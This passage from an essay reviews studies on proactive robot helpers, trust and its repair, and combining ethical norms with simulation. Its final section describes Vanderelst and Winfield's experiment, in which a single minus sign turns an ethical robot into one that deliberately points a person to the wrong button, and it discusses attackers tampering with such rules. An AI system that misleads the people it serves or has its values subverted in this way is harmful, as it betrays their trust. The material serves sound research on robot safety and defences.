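- The first helped only when the person asked.
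- The second waited until the person seemed to be stuck, which it judged by how long the next step was taking.
- The third helped whenever it could do something that didn't get in the person's way.

The third robot did about half of the steps. People who could decide when the robot helped also gave it about half of the steps, but they took longer and spent more time idle than with the third robot. Thirteen of the 18 participants liked the robot that helped unasked best, four preferred to ask for help, and one preferred the robot that waited. Fourteen ranked the waiting robot last, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant".

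This counts against having Walter stand and watch out of respect for Oscar's pride. But the objects in the middle of the table belonged to nobody in particular, whereas the orange balls are Oscar's responsibility. Someone may welcome unrequested help with a shared tray but resent a robot that finishes their share of a job.

Ten years later, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder version, also with 18 people. Participants saw a pattern of seven colours for 30 seconds and built a tower of toy bricks from memory. Each layer needed one brick from the far side of the table. They did this once alone, once with a small wheeled robot that fetched bricks and named colours on request, and once with a robot that fetched the distant bricks and pointed out mistakes without being asked.

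Twelve people preferred the robot that took the initiative, five preferred to ask for help, and one preferred to work alone. Yet people finished the task fastest alone, and took about equally long with either kind of help. Arreghini and colleagues think that people lost time waiting for the robot. Participants seem to have accepted this in return for less effort, since they found the task less physically demanding with help. So Walter shouldn't assume that its help saves time, because the job may take longer if Oscar stops to watch what Walter is doing.

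In this experiment, an operator at a nearby desk steered the robot, though the participants thought the operator was only monitoring it. The robot therefore acted with roughly a person's understanding of the situation. An autonomous robot would sometimes fetch the wrong brick, and people might then like its initiative less.

Munzer, Mollard and Lopes (2017), in *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a robot that made its own decisions. Ten people assembled toolboxes with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. In one condition, they had to order every action on a tablet. In the other, the robot learned from the first assembly, then acted by itself when it was confident and asked for confirmation when it wasn't. Nine of the ten preferred the robot that learned, but people were also more afraid of it. It sometimes failed at its actions, and Munzer and colleagues suspect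 that a more precise robot would frighten people less.

People differ in how soon they want help. In interviews reported in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), participants liked the idea of a robot that offers help, and their hesitation to ask had harmed their performance. But six said help can come too promptly, and one thought an expert would dislike it. Oscar may therefore struggle if the robot waits for him to ask, or feel insulted if it steps in at once.

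### Does asking permission build trust?

Wilson and colleagues expect Walter to earn trust by asking before it picks up one of Oscar's balls. None of these experiments tests that. In two of them the person asks the robot for help, and in the third, by Munzer and colleagues, the robot asks only when it is unsure. Munzer and colleagues didn't compare their robot with one that acts just as often but never asks, so they can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of learning.

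The nearest figures are from Arreghini and colleagues, whose participants rated their trust in the robot at 6.2 out of 7 when it waited for requests and 6.5 when it didn't. They report no significant difference. Both ratings are so close to the maximum that a short, pleasant task probably can't reveal much about trust.

People want a robot to ask before it deals with private matters. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) describes a coaching robot that might, at an event, share what it knows about someone. Of 200 respondents, 99 wanted it to ask permission beforehand, 100 both beforehand and at the event, and one only at the event. This supports a norm of asking about personal information, but it doesn't show that asking about an orange ball would make Oscar trust Walter more.

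Deferring to people could even make a robot seem less competent. In an experiment reported in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), participants and a partner each estimated a length on a screen. Participants believed the partner was either a humanoid robot they had met earlier or a computer. In some rounds the partner could revise its estimate after seeing the participant's, and the researchers controlled how far it moved towards the participant's estimate. People lost confidence in the robot's competence when it deferred to them a lot, but they were unwilling to show the robot this and kept taking its estimates into account. Neither effect appeared with the computer.

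Deferring to someone on a question of fact is different from asking permission, so Walter might ask about the balls without seeming incompetent. But Oscar could lose confidence and remain polite, and a robot that judges his trust by how cooperative he is could miss the change.

### After a robot breaks a norm

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports an experiment in which a small humanoid robot deliberately damaged people's trust and then tried to repair it. Twenty-four people took part, but the researchers excluded ten because of technical problems. They measured trust with the MDMT, a questionnaire that separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in its moral character.

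Overall trust fell after the violation and rose again after the repair. Moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). Someone could plausibly stop thinking a robot is honest or considerate and still think it is capable. But with 14 people, a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that performance trust stayed the same.

A robot's attempts to repair trust may also stop working. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Esterwood and Robert's finding that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations. The paper also reports, from a review of many studies, that trust correlates more strongly with reliability (0.60) than with transparency or warmth (0.45 each).

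These results raise a problem for a robot whose predictions can override its norms. Suppose Walter normally asks first, but helps without asking when it predicts that Oscar won't mind. If it does this in 50 jobs and is wrong one time in ten, it will take over Oscar's work against his wishes five times. By the fifth time, explaining its good intentions may not help much. Walter could avoid most of these mistakes by rarely overriding its norms, but it would then ask some unnecessary questions.

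None of this work measures prosocial concern. The researchers studied the person working with the robot, not a team waiting for the field or neighbours watching a medical visit.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A proper test could use a job like Oscar's, in which a person and a robot each clear their share of balls from a sports hall that another group has booked afterwards. The first robot would have only norms, including every exception its designers can think of. The second would simulate outcomes and rank them with a utility function that covers all three criteria, since it needs some ranking to choose. The third would have norms and simulation. All three would have the same body, voice, sensors and list of possible actions. Otherwise people might prefer the livelier robot, as they may have done with SONAR.

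Most days would be routine, but on a few something unusual would happen, such as water leaking towards an electric cable, or the next group arriving early with a child who needs to sit down. The researchers should choose these events only after the designers have finished their work. If the designers knew about the leak, they could write an exception for it, and the test would no longer show how each robot handles a case that nobody foresaw.

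| Criterion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Time to clear the hall, including the robot's thinking time, and how long the person stands idle |
| Solidarity | Performance trust and moral trust after every session, how often the person checks or redoes the robot's work, and whether they choose to keep the robot at the end |
| Prosocial concern | How long the next group has to wait, and ratings from that group and from bystanders who don't know which robot they are watching |

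Solidarity takes time to develop, so each participant should work with the same robot for perhaps ten weekly sessions. In the studies by Baraglia et al. and Arreghini et al., every participant tried every version of the robot. That works well for comparing first impressions, but trust lost with one version could affect how people treat the next.

The test would need about 64 people per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two robots, at the usual 5% significance level. With three robots and ten sessions per person, that comes to 1,920 sessions.

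If Wilson and colleagues are right, people should trust the hybrid as much as the norm-based robot on ordinary days, and it should handle surprises at least as well as the simulating robot. If the norm-based robot handles surprises just as well, simulation isn't worth adding for that job. If people trust the simulating robot just as much, the stored norms add little. A smaller experiment could test the assumption about permission by comparing a robot that always asks before helping with one that always helps without asking.

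### Turning a prediction into something a norm can use

A combined robot can go wrong even when its norms are good and its predictions are accurate, because it can misjudge whether a predicted outcome violates a norm. Walter's simulator might predict that the last orange ball will be in its bin in 40 seconds and that Oscar will be standing 12 metres away. Walter also has a norm against belittling a colleague, so it needs some way to decide whether that outcome would count as belittling Oscar.

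A designer could add a rule that doing more than half of a colleague's share is belittling, but this rule is neither a prediction nor a norm of Oscar's community. If the rule is wrong, Walter will misjudge its options even if its other parts work well. The law-abiding arm had this problem with a much simpler term, because its rule didn't specify whether a cube with one corner in the centre cell counted as being in it.

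In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics and concluded that researchers had hardly explored how to turn evidence into a form these systems can use. The case studies either used very simple methods or supplied the evidence in that form from the start. Arkin's governor, for instance, assumed that targets were accurately identified, and its scenarios provided that information.

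Small errors in translation can change a decision. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learns from ethicists how to choose between two actions. It scores each action on features such as privacy and safety, then compares the scores. One of its rules might favour an action that scores slightly better on safety but more than 2 points worse on privacy. This rule applies if the translator puts the privacy difference at 3, but if it puts the difference at 2, another rule applies and may favour the other action.

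Simulation may not work at all for some norms. Dennis and Fisher think simulation can predict risks to safety but is not effective for risks to a person's free will. They also doubt that simulating the flow of information would be enough to protect privacy in a small group such as a family and its health workers. For example, a robot could correctly predict that a daughter will overhear her father's diagnosis, but that prediction would not show whether he wants her to hear it.

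Dennis and Fisher propose giving the robot several "evidential reasoners", each specialising in one kind of concern, such as safety, privacy or politeness. Each would describe the robot's options in logical terms, and an arbiter with readable rules would choose between them. A simulator could supply the evidence about safety while another program dealt with privacy. Engineers could also examine the arbiter separately. But someone would still have to write the part that recognises belittling, and Dennis and Fisher say that the arrangement doesn't solve any of the difficulties they list.

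Sometimes the robot can ask instead of translating. In one of their examples, a home robot sees the owner smoking. It could check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, let them continue. This requires a conversation but no simulation of the owner's autonomy.

### When the robot takes too long

Simulation is slow, and a hybrid also needs time to translate the results and apply its norms. Dennis and Fisher note that a system advising a committee may have minutes to reason, while one that prevents accidents has to react quickly. With several reasoners, the arbiter may have to wait for the slowest. If it doesn't wait, it needs a rule for what to do when, say, the safety reasoner has returned a result and the privacy reasoner hasn't.

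Delay can also affect the relationship. Nobody complained about SONAR's extra third of a second, but some people called a PR2 lazy when it held back until they needed it. They couldn't see its reasons. Oscar might think the same of a robot that stands still for ten seconds while it works out whether helping would hurt his dignity, and by then he may have picked up the ball himself. Walter could at least tell him that it is wondering whether he would like some help.

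### Whose mind and whose norms?

A robot that predicts a person's feelings needs a model of that person, which researchers often call a theory of mind. Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, argue that people who study human-robot interaction should abandon the concept.

Elmadagli and Renoux object first to the history of theory of mind. Psychologists developed much of the theory by treating autistic children as lacking an ability other children have, and measured it with tests of false belief such as the story of Sally and her marble. Elmadagli and Renoux point out that many autistic people pass these tests and many non-autistic people fail them. The tests also rely on complex language, and autistic people who improve at them don't seem to get better ratings of social adjustment from parents or teachers.

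Their other objection matters more for Walter. Damian Milton, an autistic scholar, describes a "double-empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people have equal difficulty understanding each other. People judge others partly by their own experience, so they are less accurate about someone whose life has been very different. Studies of human-robot interaction also draw heavily on people from Western, educated and rich societies, and on people without disabilities. A robot built from such studies could similarly misjudge people outside these groups.

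Suppose Oscar is autistic and rarely looks at Walter while he works. A model based on other people might classify this as annoyance, and Walter might then stop offering help that Oscar wants. A norm of asking Oscar whether he wants help would avoid the mistake, so in this case adding simulation makes the robot worse.

Elmadagli and Renoux agree that a robot needs to take other people's perspectives and handle false beliefs to collaborate. They want researchers to study these abilities without the label "theory of mind" and its assumptions. But dropping the label wouldn't correct a biased model. A robot that "tracks beliefs" could misread Oscar just as badly as one with a "theory of mind". Including people like Oscar when designing and testing the model would help, as would letting his answers correct it.

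They also quote Gurney and Pynadath, who surveyed artificial theories of mind and argue that roboticists can take whatever is useful from psychology and improve on it without having to justify their choices. This is fair to the extent that a model can be useful without describing how people really think. For example, the robot that predicted the moods of ten people solving chess puzzles kept them more engaged. But usefulness has to be measured for the people who will live with the robot, and an average over ten volunteers can hide one whom the robot consistently misunderstands.

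The norms raise the same issue. Dennis and Fisher note that there is no consensus on which moral values are fundamental or how to settle conflicts between them. A norm about eye contact or personal distance may suit most people in a community but make some uncomfortable. A hybrid can also combine the standards of different groups without anyone noticing. Its norms may come from a survey of the neighbourhood, while its model of feelings comes from students in a laboratory and a programmer sets the limit at which one overrides the other.

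Letting Oscar adjust the norms would give him some say in how Walter behaves. For example, he could tell Walter to help without asking. But he shouldn't be able to stop it from considering the players waiting to use the field, and someone with worse intentions might be able to change the same settings he can.

### From helper to aggressor in one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little such a person would have to change. They based their experiment on a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two NAO robots stood in an arena where two spots on the floor served as buttons. One NAO played the human and walked towards a button without knowing whether it was the right one. The other had the answer and an ethical layer like that of the group's earlier robot.

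About once a second, the layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each from 0 to 1 by its distance from the wrong button. One line of code then calculated the action's desirability from these scores. The researchers wrote three versions of that line, where H is the human's score and R is the robot's.

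| Robot | Desirability | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | H | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | R | Goes to the right button itself and blocks her | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −H | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive version differs from the ethical one by a minus sign in front of the score, H. If the human is on her way to the correct button and the robot does nothing, she will end up far from the wrong one and H will be close to 1. If the robot points to the wrong button, she will go there and H will be about 0.08. The ethical robot does nothing because that gives the higher score. With the minus sign, the scores become about −1 and −0.08, so the aggressive robot scores higher by misleading her and points to the wrong button.

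The robot could mislead the proxy human only because it predicted that she would follow its advice. She always did, but a real person would probably stop listening after losing a few times. Someone who had worked happily with the robot for months might take longer to become suspicious, so the trust that supports solidarity would also make the robot's deception more effective.

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result unsurprising, because helping and harming someone require the same knowledge. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings, and above all hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. They admit that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but argue that an ethical robot is uniquely vulnerable because a few rules direct its behaviour.

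This is a drawback of a separate ethical layer. Keeping the robot's values in one readable place lets engineers inspect them, but it also lets an attacker see what to change. Spreading the values through a large neural network would make the minus sign harder for an attacker to find, but would also make faults and attacks harder to detect.

If a hybrid is attacked, its knowledge of the person seems more dangerous than its rules. An attacker could hurt people by changing a norm from "forbidden" to "required" in a robot that can't simulate, but that robot couldn't work out which lie a particular person would believe. Because a hybrid can work this out, it needs better protection than a robot with norms alone.

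Vanderelst and Winfield suggest fixing the rules so that users can't change them, encrypting them, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server. If the server didn't confirm the rules, the robot would switch off its ethical layer and keep running. This would stop the aggressive NAO from misleading anyone. But if a robot's ethical layer rescues people, an attacker could stop the rescues just by cutting the connection. Such a robot should keep a few simple prohibitions that work without the server, and it should tell people that it can no longer protect them.

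Engineers could also run a model checker on the installed rules before each shift. The first-law check on the NAO's decision module took 43 seconds for two tasks and should catch a reversed comparison in that module, but it would miss a stray minus sign in the code that calculates the distances.

Vanderelst and Winfield don't think technical measures will stop a determined attacker, and they call for regulation. They have serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even under strong governance. Their experiment supports the warning that such robots are easy to corrupt. Whether to build them also depends on how many people they would protect and how often attacks would succeed, and an experiment with two NAOs in an arena can't measure either.
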